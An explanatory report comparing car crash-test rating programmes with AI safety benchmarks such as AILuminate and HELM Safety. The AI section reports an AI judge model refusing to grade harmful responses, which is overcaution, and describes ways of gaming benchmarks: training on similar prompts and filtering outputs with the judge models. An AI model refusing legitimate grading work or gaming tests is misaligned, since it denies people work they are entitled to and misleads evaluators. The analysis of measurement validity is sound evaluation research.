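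The side test shows the biggest differences in death risk found in a large sample. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 by the number involved in them. This partly removes the effect of reckless driving, because reckless drivers add to both numbers. They also adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 percent for those rated marginal.

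All the vehicles in the study had standard side airbags that protected the head and torso, so the difference can't come from some cars having airbags and others not. The structural grade predicted deaths better than any other component.

Except for those rated marginal, vehicles with better side ratings also had lower death rates in other types of crash. Teoh and Lund take this as a sign that a strong cabin helps in every kind of crash. It could equally mean that more careful drivers buy better-rated cars, since these death rates were per registered vehicle and so depended on how often people crashed. But for left-side crashes, the two ways of calculating risk gave similar results, which suggests that differences in crash frequency were not the main explanation.

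Cars with the same top rating in the side test may also differ in ways that matter for safety. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) compared the test's individual measurements with driver deaths from 2000 to 2016. Every measurement they examined was linked to the risk of death, even though for most of them at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already within the range for a good grade. For example, 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors was associated with a 30 percent lower risk. Raising a test's thresholds can make such differences show up in the ratings again.

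### Twelve percent for the small overlap rating

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, used much the same method for frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers involved in police-reported crashes and adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

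| Driver-side small overlap rating | Risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with poor |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not significant) |

The order is what we would expect if the test measures something real. But good and acceptable are only one point apart, so a buyer who chose an acceptable car over a good one probably gave up little safety.

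Driver differences could still account for some of the 12 percent, because police data don't record everything about how people drive. Two drivers of the same age and sex, for example, may crash at very different speeds. But if careful driving explained the reduction, drivers of good-rated vehicles should also do better in crashes unrelated to the test. Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* reports that these drivers had a 6 percent lower risk of death across all types of crash. If about half of driver deaths happen in frontal crashes, a 12 percent reduction in those and none in the rest would give 6 percent. This is some evidence against the driver explanation, but the check is rough because the frontal share is an assumption and both percentages are uncertain.

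### How large the effect could be at the corner

The 12 percent covers every kind of frontal crash, including many in which the strength of the car's front corner makes little difference. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), federal databases don't contain enough information to identify small overlap crashes. IIHS expects the effect in those crashes to be much larger.

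A simple calculation gives an idea of how much larger. Let *s* be the share of frontal deaths that happen in small overlap crashes and *r* the reduction in risk within those crashes. If a good rating makes no difference in other frontal crashes, the overall reduction is *R* = *sr*, so

$$r = \frac{R}{s} = \frac{0.12}{s}$$

| Small overlap share of frontal deaths | Reduction within small overlap crashes |
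|---|---|
| 34% | 35% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 13% | 92% |
| 8% | 150% (impossible) |

If small overlap crashes make up about a quarter of the total, as in IIHS's crash investigations, a good rating would cut the risk of death in them by roughly half. If they make up 34 percent, as in Swedish data, it would cut the risk by about a third.

The calculation assumes that the 12 percent is due entirely to the car rather than its driver. It also assumes that the share applies to driver deaths in poor-rated vehicles on US roads, although neither the IIHS share nor the Swedish one comes from that group.

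The assumption that a good rating doesn't affect deaths in other frontal crashes is probably wrong, because a stronger cabin should help in some of them. If those deaths also fell by 5 percent, and small overlap crashes were a quarter of the total, the reduction within small overlap crashes would be 33 percent instead of 48.

According to the automaker-funded study in the last row of the table, crashes that closely matched the IIHS test accounted for 4 to 8 percent of serious injuries and deaths. If they account for a similar share of deaths alone, preventing all of those deaths would reduce frontal deaths by at most 8 percent. The rest of the 12 percent would have to come from crashes that don't closely match the test, or from differences between drivers. The first possibility would be good news, because it would mean the redesigns also help outside the test conditions.

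### From death rates to lives saved

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that better results in IIHS's front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The driver-side small overlap test accounts for about 3,600 of them. For each year and test, they calculated

$$L = \frac{F\,E\,(G_t - G_0)}{1 - E\,G_t}$$

where *F* is the number of deaths, *E* is the reduction in risk that goes with a good rating, *G*ₜ is the share of rated vehicles on the road with a good rating that year, and *G*₀ is the share in the starting year. Suppose 1,000 people died, a good rating cut the risk by 20 percent, and the share of good-rated vehicles had risen from 10 to 60 percent. The formula gives 114 lives saved.

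The result depends heavily on *E*. For the driver-side small overlap test, Schumacher and colleagues used 20 percent for belted occupants and 25 percent for unbelted ones, without adjusting for driver age, sex or vehicle weight. They describe these figures as slightly higher than Teoh and Monfort's result, but Teoh and Monfort compared good-rated vehicles with poor-rated ones, while Schumacher and colleagues compared good-rated vehicles with all those rated below good. If the three lower grades were equally common, Teoh and Monfort's figures would imply a difference of only about 7 percent between good-rated vehicles and all others. Using 7 percent in the example above reduces the number of lives saved from 114 to 37.

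The higher figure is based on deaths per registered vehicle, so it may partly reflect safer drivers or vehicles that avoid more crashes. For the newer passenger-side test, the estimate for belted occupants was only 3 percent.

The formula also assumes that without IIHS's tests, the share of good-rated vehicles would not have changed. Some manufacturers would surely have improved their cars anyway, as Volvo did. Schumacher and colleagues note that when NHTSA counted the lives saved by vehicle technology, it credited none directly to a testing program after the first few years of NCAP, because it had already counted the vehicle improvements made in the same period.

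### The charge of tuning to one speed

David Viano, an injury researcher who formerly worked at General Motors, argued in 2024 that the government's frontal NCAP test no longer reflects real injuries. Viano had supported the test and still credits it with major improvements in its early years. He objects that manufacturers have since been tuning seat belts and airbags for star ratings.

Viano compared NCAP results for 31 small and midsize cars built around 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. Intrusion at the firewall fell from about 24 cm in the 1980 cars to less than 2 cm in the 2020 cars. The driver dummy's head injury score dropped 40 percent from 1980 to 1990 and was 76 percent below its 1980 level by 2020, but the change after 1990 was not statistically significant. Chest acceleration fell 18 percent in the first decade and barely changed afterward. Viano concluded that the dummies' readings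 had not changed meaningfully for 20 years.

He then looked at real frontal crashes in federal data from 1989 to 2020. Among belted drivers, 1.66 percent had serious or fatal injuries in vehicles from model years 1961 to 1989, compared with 1.39 percent in vehicles from model years 2010 to 2021. For belted front passengers, the figures were 1.52 and 1.42 percent. Neither difference was significant.

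Viano's explanation starts with the fact that few people crash as hard as the NCAP test. A car that hits the barrier at 35 mph bounces back, so its speed changes by about 39 mph. Only 0.33 percent of belted occupants in frontal crashes had a speed change of 35 to 40 mph. About 7.3 percent of those people were severely injured or killed, against 0.279 percent of all belted occupants. Crashes of the tested severity therefore account for only about 24 of every 279 occupants severely injured or killed, or 8.6 percent. About half of the severe injuries happen at speed changes below 26 mph.

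Suppose a manufacturer stiffens a car's structure and restraints and halves the risk at 35 to 40 mph. That prevents 12 of the 279 injuries, but if the stiffer design raises the risk at all other speeds by 5 percent, it causes about 13 new ones. Viano thinks something like this happened. Severe injury rates in crashes above 35 mph were about half as high in data from 1994 to 2015 as in data from 1988 to 1991, but in crashes between 20 and 30 mph they were more than twice as high. He calculated that the gains at high speed and the losses at low speed almost exactly canceled out.

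Viano also cites several studies that found no link between NCAP scores and real injuries. In 1983, Grush and colleagues found 207 driver deaths per million registered cars a year in models that met the head injury limit and 217 in models that exceeded it. Libertiny argued in 1995 that the differences between good and poor scores were too small to guide buyers. In 2001, Lavelle found that very few real crashes matched the test and that the dummy measurements did not correlate with real injuries. Nirula and colleagues found in 2004 that head and chest readings predicted brain and chest injuries poorly.

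### Whether the flat trend is real

Viano's injury data are too imprecise to show that cars stopped improving. The two rates for belted drivers have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points. Treating them as independent, the difference between them is

$$1.66 - 1.39 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.37^2 + 0.33^2} = 0.27 \pm 0.97$$

percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 75 percent fall in risk to a 42 percent rise. A real improvement of 12 or 25 percent, the size that Kahane and Teoh and Monfort report, could easily go unnoticed. The same problem affects the dummy readings, because each group after 1980 had only five or six cars, and repeated tests of a single model gave head injury scores that varied by about 26 percent.

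The comparison across model years doesn't adjust for age or crash severity. Belt use may distort it too. Of the seriously injured drivers, 30 percent wore belts in the oldest vehicles and 65 percent in the newest. People who wore belts when few others did were probably more cautious in other ways, which would make the old cars look safer than they were.

The calculation in which gains and losses cancel out depends partly on a guess. Viano had no figures from the earlier period for crashes below 20 mph, so he assumed that the old risk was 40 percent of the new one, as it was between 20 and 30 mph. About 29 percent of severe injuries happen in crashes below 20 mph, and the assumption accounts for more than half of the supposed losses. If the risk in these crashes had stayed the same, the older rates would have produced about 18 percent more severe injuries overall than the newer rates.

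Viano's figures also show that the risk of severe injury at 35 to 40 mph fell by about half, from 14.1 to 7.3 percent. He doesn't claim to know why, but we would expect such a drop if designing cars for the test made them safer in similar crashes. *Developments in car crash safety since the 1980s* (2020) used two-car crashes in Sweden from 2000 to 2019 and found steady improvement in cars launched since the 1980s. Comparing two cars in the same crash isolates crashworthiness better than comparing injury rates across model years.

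The earlier null results are some evidence against the tests, but some of the studies had limitations. Grush and colleagues used deaths per registered car, the measure on which the Corvette and the Volvo differed so much. Their study also came out before most states required seat belts, and Kahane notes that too few belted people had died at the time for a good comparison. Lavelle had few matching crashes. Nirula and colleagues controlled for other factors, so their result is harder to dismiss. NHTSA researchers, however, found strong links in Texas crash data in 1985 and 1988.

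Changes in car weight complicate every comparison over time. The cars in Viano's sample grew from an average of about 1,290 kg around 1980 to 1,730 kg around 2020, and heavier cars protect their own occupants better. Some of the improvement that others attribute to ratings may therefore come from weight, though Teoh and Monfort adjusted for it. The added weight should also have lowered the injury rates in Viano's data, so if the flat trend is real, something else must have raised them.

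Much of the disagreement arises because Viano and IIHS studied different things. Viano examined a full-width test that grades cars by dummy readings, and his injury data cover every frontal crash serious enough for a car to be towed. IIHS's studies concern tests that also measure intrusion, and they compare cars with different ratings over the same years. It could be true both that manufacturers overtune airbags for NCAP and that stronger corners save lives in small overlap crashes. Viano's warning still applies to the small overlap test, which also uses a single speed, and some redesigned cars did slow down more sharply in it. None of these studies measured whether those cars injure more people in milder crashes.

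Researchers on both sides had employers that give reason for caution. Teoh, Monfort, Lund and Arbelaez worked for IIHS when they evaluated its ratings, and insurers have given IIHS and its affiliate about $600 million over the years. Kahane worked for the agency that runs NCAP. Viano reported no conflict of interest, but he used to work for a company whose cars the program rates. GAO and two university economists, Harless and Hoffer, had less at stake. They also found that ratings predict deaths, but their results were narrower than those the testing organizations reported. GAO found the link only for the worst fifth of vehicles, and Harless and Hoffer found it for cars but not trucks.

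## Revision records: how crash-test programmes change their tests

When nearly every car earns the top grade, buyers cannot see differences between cars unless the rating program changes its tests or scoring. IIHS, Euro NCAP and the US NCAP all do this, but at very different speeds. IIHS changes the requirements for its awards in most years, and Euro NCAP updates its criteria every three years. NHTSA decided on a major upgrade of the US NCAP in 2008, and the next large set of changes reached buyers with 2027 models.

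### Harder tests, lower grades

IIHS's autumn 2026 results include one saturated crash test and two that IIHS had recently made harder. The table counts the grades of 13 vehicles, seven from IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) and six from the October results that IIHS (2026) published with an award for the Nissan Kicks.

| | Small overlap | Side | Moderate overlap |
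|---|---|---|---|
| Latest major change | Passenger side added, 2017 | Heavier, faster barrier, 2021 | Rear-seat dummy added, 2022 |
| Good | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Information in the rating | 0 bits | 0.62 bits | 1.88 bits |

The small overlap column has only 12 vehicles because the Lexus IS had no rating in that test. The small overlap ratings of the first 11 cars, tested in 2012, had an entropy of 1.82 bits. According to IIHS, about 10 percent of vehicles earned good ratings and 40 percent earned poor ones when the test was new. Virtually all earned good ratings by 2023, so manufacturers took about 11 years to saturate the test.

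The moderate overlap rating, by contrast, had barely distinguished new cars since the 2013 model year, but in these results it separates them better than either of the other two ratings. The 13 vehicles are not a random sample, and two are versions of the Toyota RAV4, though that can hardly explain such a large difference between the columns.

IIHS kept the basic setup of the side test but raised the barrier's weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. This gives the barrier about 80 percent more energy ((4,200/3,300) × (37/31)² ≈ 1.81). Only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, but five years later 11 of the 13 vehicles in the table did.

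IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver in its moderate overlap test and kept the speed, barrier and overlap the same. The case for this change dates from a 2014 study by IIHS and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which used federal data on crashes from 2007 to 2012. In vehicles of model year 2007 or later, people wearing seat belts in the back were more likely to die than those in the front, after adjustment for age and sex. In IIHS's report on the study, Anne McCartt of IIHS explained that the front seat had become safer, while the risk in the back seat was similar across model years.

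Nearly every car shared this weakness in rear-seat protection. US rating programs put their dummies in the front seats for frontal crash tests, and federal rules required only static tests of rear restraints. Manufacturers had fitted the front seats with airbags and with belts that tighten at the start of a crash, but no car on the market had a rear-seat airbag for frontal crashes. One reason for the neglect was that only 12 percent of the people in the crashes studied sat in the back, and more than half of those were children under 13. IIHS added a rear dummy eight years after the study, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs tested with it earned good ratings.

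The Nissan Kicks shows how quickly a manufacturer can respond to a poor rating. The version redesigned for the 2025 model year earned a poor rating in the moderate overlap test. Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and vehicles built after June 2026 earn a good rating. IIHS mentions no structural changes, so the fix was probably much cheaper than the work many cars needed for the small overlap test. However, the rear dummy is small, so its readings don't show how well the new belts would protect a large adult.

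### Awards with a year's grace

IIHS publishes a bad grade as soon as it has run the test, but it has sometimes given manufacturers more time before the grade disqualifies a car from an award. For 2013, a car could win Top Safety Pick with good ratings in the four older tests, whatever its small overlap rating. A new award, Top Safety Pick+, also required a good or acceptable small overlap rating. Only 13 vehicles qualified at the start of the award year.

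But a 2013 award winner could have a poor small overlap rating. For 2014, IIHS required a good or acceptable rating even for the basic award. The number of winners still rose, from 39 at the end of 2013 to 71 a year later.

For 2015, IIHS raised the requirements for the plus again, this time for automatic braking. Fifteen vehicles lost the plus and dropped to the basic award. Adrian Lund of IIHS said those models were "still great choices for safety". They were as safe as before, but a buyer who knew only that a car had lost its plus might well have thought it had become less safe.

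By 2026, both awards required good ratings in all three crash tests. In the October results, the Audi Q3 earned a good rating in every other evaluation, including both automatic braking tests and the headlight test, but it won no award because its moderate overlap rating was poor. Good ratings elsewhere can't make up for one serious weakness. Duong and Scott estimate that an award raises sales by about 11 percent, so Audi has a clear reason to improve the back seat.

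### NHTSA's long procedure

To change its program, NHTSA, a government agency, does any research it needs, asks for public comments, publishes a decision that answers them, and then sets a starting date. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) sets four conditions for adding a technology: a known safety need, designs that could reduce the problem, a prospect that those designs would improve safety, and an objective test of their performance.

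These conditions protect manufacturers from arbitrary tests but make it harder to use the program to discover problems. NHTSA needs evidence that a remedy exists before it can publish ratings that would push manufacturers to look for one. The small overlap test would probably have met that condition, because Volvo had been designing cars for such crashes since the early 1990s.

The procedure is also slow. In December 2015, NHTSA proposed a broad overhaul of the program, and many commenters replied that the proposal lacked detail. NHTSA held a public meeting in 2018 and published a new proposal in March 2022, which drew more than 4,000 comments. By then Congress had passed a law ordering NHTSA to finish the process it had started in 2015. NHTSA announced its decision in December 2024, nine years after its first proposal. It added tests of blind spot systems, lane keeping and automatic braking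 for pedestrians, but left the crash tests for occupants largely unchanged.

The new lane-keeping test is harder to pass with a narrow design. In the old test of lane departure warnings, NHTSA ran five trials in each of six conditions. A system passed if it succeeded in at least three of the five trials in each condition and at least 20 of the 30 overall. The new test has ten combinations of line type and drift direction, each tried once at five sideways speeds, and the system must pass all 50 trials.

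Suppose that a system succeeds in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of passing the new test is

$$P = p^{50}$$

A system that works 90 percent of the time would have passed the old test about 95 percent of the time, but would pass the new one only 0.5 percent of the time. Even a system that works 99 percent of the time would pass only about 61 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real failures aren't independent. A system that can't detect one kind of line will fail all the trials that use it. BMW argued that NHTSA should allow a failed run, since no system works perfectly on the road. NHTSA answered that a test with no tolerance for failure gives buyers the best assurance.

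Some commenters wanted NHTSA to save effort by testing only one direction or only the hardest kind of line. NHTSA refused because its own tests had found systems that failed in one direction and passed in the other, much as some SUVs had held up on only one side. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned that manufacturers might design to the test if the hardest conditions did not cover the ones NHTSA removed. But a crash-test program can't easily use 50 conditions, because each trial destroys a car.

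### A roadmap that keeps moving

The 2024 decision also includes a roadmap of planned changes through 2033. Congress requires NHTSA to produce this roadmap and update it at least every four years. In August 2026, NHTSA proposed a new version that runs to 2035 and postpones many of the changes, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary by a policy-tracking service.

| Planned change | Start in the 2024 roadmap | Start in the 2026 proposal |
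|---|---|---|
| Rating for crash avoidance technology | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Updated crashworthiness and overall ratings, new window sticker | Late 2027 | Late 2029 |
| Monitoring of drowsy drivers | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |
| Systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit | No date | 2035 |

The first two dates in the last column are the 2024 roadmap dates plus the one-year and two-year delays that PRIA reports. The public had until October 16, 2026, to comment.

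The 2024 roadmap also included an angled frontal test, using the newer THOR dummy, to start in late 2027. If this test is delayed along with the crashworthiness ratings, its first results will come about 20 years after NHTSA's 2009 review of frontal deaths drew attention to corner and oblique impacts.

Earlier changes were also delayed. NHTSA planned to introduce its 2008 upgrade with model year 2010, but it took effect a year late. The changes NHTSA adopted in 2024 were due for model year 2026, but the agency postponed them in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). Shepardson (2025) reported that a group representing nearly all major automakers had complained in April that NHTSA had not published its procedures for testing pedestrian protection. According to the law firm Sidley's note *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, NHTSA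 gave the late procedures as part of the reason for the postponement.

The automakers' argument was reasonable. Model year 2026 began in September 2025, only nine months after the decision, and engineers can't design for a test without knowing how the laboratory will run it. But the delay also held back all the other changes, including tests whose procedures NHTSA had settled.

The postponed changes took effect for model year 2027. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the new pedestrian protection criteria. The count leaves out models that failed and those whose manufacturers submitted no results, so it isn't a pass rate.

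The August 2026 proposal would also drop two old tests, a rollover test in which the car makes a sharp double turn and a test of the danger that side airbags pose to people sitting too close to them. NHTSA believes that both have achieved their original goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test*. But PRIA reports that NHTSA also found no correlation between the airbag procedures and real injuries, and that laboratories had trouble reproducing the results. If the airbag test never predicted injuries, it is hard to know whether it prevented any. However, a test that led every manufacturer to remove a danger might also show no correlation afterward, because no dangerous cars would be left for comparison.

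Some items leave the program because the law starts to require them. NHTSA stopped listing electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, among its recommended technologies after a federal standard made it compulsory. Automatic braking is on the same path. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with a new rule requiring it, and NHTSA made its rating tests compatible with that rule. This is a sensible way to retire a saturated rating, because buyers no longer need to compare cars on a feature that all of them must have, and manufacturers can't drop the feature once the ratings stop covering it.

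### The European timetable

Euro NCAP updates its criteria every three years, so manufacturers in Europe know roughly when the next revision will come. In 2026 it reorganized its assessments into four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection, and help after a crash. Each rating expires after six years, even if the car has not changed.

Five stars had become common before the overhaul. In one round of results under the earlier criteria, Euro NCAP gave five stars to 18 of 23 cars. A buyer who picked two of the 23 at random would have had a 36 percent chance of getting one car with five stars and one without. Euro NCAP also publishes percentage scores, which show differences not visible in the star ratings. Scores for protecting adults ranged from 93 percent for the best cars to 78 percent for the BMW 2 Series Gran Coupé, a four-star car. Aled Williams, the program's director,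 advised buyers to start with the stars and then look at the separate scores.

Euro NCAP has also dealt with optional equipment, which had complicated IIHS's early side ratings. Since 2016, it has given some cars two ratings, one with standard equipment and a higher one with an optional safety pack. To get the second rating, the manufacturer has to sell a minimum share of its cars with the pack.

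NHTSA borrowed parts of its new lane-keeping test from Euro NCAP, and many commenters wanted the two programs to align further. Shared procedures save manufacturers money, but if every program tests the same thing, they may all miss a weakness outside that test. The 25 percent overlap test has spread less widely than the 40 percent one. The China Insurance Automotive Safety Index, which Chinese insurers support, adopted a 25 percent test in the late 2010s, but Euro NCAP and NHTSA did not.

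### What revision costs

The most obvious problem for buyers is that they can no longer compare ratings from different years. Euro NCAP warns that such comparisons are meaningful only if the changes between the two years were minor. IIHS keeps the same test name and the same four grades after a revision, which makes it easier to compare ratings by mistake. A used car from 2015 may be rated good in the moderate overlap test and a new one marginal, although the new car could protect its driver just as well and its rear passengers better.

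A program could run some cars through both versions of a test to measure how much of a drop in grades came from the new requirements. But it would have to crash more cars, and the money might do more good spent on testing additional models.

A car can change within a single model year. A 2026 Nissan Kicks built in May and one built in July look alike to most buyers, but only the July car is rated good in the moderate overlap test. Frequent test revisions probably make such changes more common, because they give manufacturers a reason to improve cars between redesigns.

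Test changes burden manufacturers mainly through redesign and uncertainty. Long notice reduces both and lets engineers include a change in a redesign they were already planning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, told NHTSA that ratings work best when they introduce new technology in a structured and predictable way.

Long notice also changes what the first results measure. The 11 cars IIHS crashed in 2012 showed how well manufacturers had protected people in a crash that no published rating covered. If IIHS had announced the protocol five years earlier, more of those cars would probably have earned good ratings, and their drivers would have been safer. But buyers and researchers would have learned less about how those manufacturers handled dangers that nobody was testing.

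## Measurements of AI safety test suites

Crash-test programs publish their protocols in full, but some AI safety test suites keep half or all of their items secret so that developers can't train a model on the exact prompts. Developers can still train on similar prompts. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, such training improved a model's score on the test but not its results in separate audits. There is little evidence on how any suite's scores relate to harm in real use.

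### AILuminate, from prompt to grade

AILuminate is similar to a crash-test rating in that an outside organization tests a chatbot and publishes a grade of one or two words. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project to compare the speed of computer systems, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards.

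| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful only in some settings) | Sexual content; specialized advice on elections, money, health or law |

A written standard defines a violation in each category. A response may describe violent crimes, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and nobody checks whether the advice is accurate.

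Three contractors supplied the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official tests, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. In some prompts, the user asks outright for something harmful, and in others the user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None of the prompts simulates an expert attacker, and every test consists of one message and one reply.

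Developers can get the practice set, but MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret, as held-out items, and has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, however, MLCommons has to send the prompts to those servers, and Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. The rules forbid developers to tune a system to refuse the listed topics selectively, and breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

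Several language models then assess whether each response violates the standard, and a formula combines their results. MLCommons keeps both the formula and which models it uses confidential. A developer who knew them could use the same models to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot were not perfectly safe.

The grade depends on the share of violating responses, *S*, and on how it compares with the share for a reference system:

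$$S = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \qquad S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as *S*ref. The last column of the table shows what the grades would require if the reference system violated the standard on 1 percent of prompts.

| Grade | Requirement | Violations in 12,000 responses |
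|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* at most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very good | *S*\* at most 0.5 | 13–60 |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61–179 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180–359 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

The requirements for the middle grades rise automatically as small open models get safer, whereas IIHS has to decide on each revision. But this also means a chatbot's grade can fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. And once the reference system violates the standard on only 0.2 percent of prompts, no chatbot can earn a very good grade, because any chatbot with half as many violations is already excellent.

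According to MLCommons, version 1.0 of the safety benchmark is still current and has results in English and French. A separate test, still in draft, covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 prompts and 109 models across all the tests in the family.

### When the judges are wrong

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the judges the largest source of error. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, and as a result the judges often flag harmless responses. If *r* is the true share of violations, *m* the share of violations the judges miss and *f* the share of harmless responses they wrongly flag, the measured share is

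$$S = r(1-m) + (1-r)f$$

The judges' errors don't cancel out when a chatbot is compared with the reference system, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that they hardly distort the grades because the same judges score both. Suppose the judges miss 5 percent of violations and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless responses. These rates are invented, since MLCommons keeps details of the judges confidential. A reference system that truly violates the standard 1 percent of the time would score 1.94 percent, and a chatbot with half as many violations would score 1.47 percent. The true ratio of 0.5 would earn a grade of "very good", but the measured ratio of 0.76 would earn only "good".

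False alarms therefore make systems look more alike than they are. At this error rate, even a chatbot that never violated the standard would have about 120 responses flagged and could not earn the top grade. Ghosh and colleagues accept that the uncertainty around a result can span several grades.

Chance also affects grades for a single hazard more than the overall grade. If the reference system has 10 violations in 1,000 prompts, a chatbot with the same underlying rate has about a 15 percent chance of getting a grade other than good. That chance is negligible for the overall grade, which covers 12,000 prompts.

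### Public items and crowded scores

Stanford's *HELM Safety* combines five existing public benchmarks, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran on 24 models. One consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Three others, including HarmBench, use harmful requests or attacks. The fifth, XSTest, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A model's overall score is the average of its five results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

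AILuminate counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would get an excellent grade unless MLCommons excluded it for breaking the rules. The same chatbot would lose points on XSTest, which also tests whether models refuse safe requests.

HELM Safety also uses language models as judges, and some candidates were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a usable verdict on only 73 percent of one set of especially harmful responses because it often refused to grade them. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B instead.

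Anyone can check a result when the test items are public, but the items can also end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers may include them deliberately or collect them from the web by accident. A model may then score higher because it has seen the questions.

HELM Safety is also close to saturation. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Kaiyom and colleagues had already warned of possible saturation when they published their first results.

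Models with similar scores near the top can still differ substantially. A model at 0.90 is five times as far from a perfect score as a model at 0.98. Smaller gaps are less reliable. One of the five benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts, so five changed verdicts there would move a model's overall score by 0.01.

AI developers are also under less pressure than carmakers to do well on any one suite. Of seven leading models Stanford HAI checked, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Almost all the developers published results on the same few capability tests. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal safety tests, but outsiders can't use those to compare models.

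On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The index gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety filters. This is realistic because a malicious user can remove an open model's filters, but a difference in scores between proprietary and open models may come from the filters rather than the models.

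### What 210 benchmarks have in common

Many of these limitations are widespread. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and recorded how each one works.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
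| Tests isolated single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A pass-or-fail rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. In AILuminate's overall score, a response that infringes a copyright counts as much as one that helps someone build a chemical weapon. The grades for individual hazards partly correct this, but they don't separate a vague hint about a weapon from working instructions. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 include a principled justification for the boundaries between levels. Yu and colleagues suggest learning from trauma medicine's Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash investigators also use.

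Only two of the 210 benchmarks were designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. Crash researchers identified the danger of small overlap crashes by studying serious injuries in good-rated cars, but a suite that tests for predefined risks has no equivalent step.

A review like this shows how common a design is, but not how misleading the resulting scores are. Yu and colleagues also coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indications of a trend.

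### Do safety scores measure capability?

A model can get a better safety score simply by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this might happen. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

They first collected scores from 26 chat models on capability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table *B* with a row for each model. They standardized each column and then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is

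$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 68 percent with one another.

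Both benchmarks measure whether people, or a model standing in for them, prefer one answer to another. People tend to prefer competent answers, so a high correlation with capability is unsurprising, and suites that count harmful responses may not show the same correlation. A correlation across models doesn't establish its cause. The developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety, which would produce the same pattern even if a test measured safety perfectly. Crash researchers have a similar problem with vehicle weight, and Teoh and Monfort adjusted for it. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would make a similar adjustment easier.

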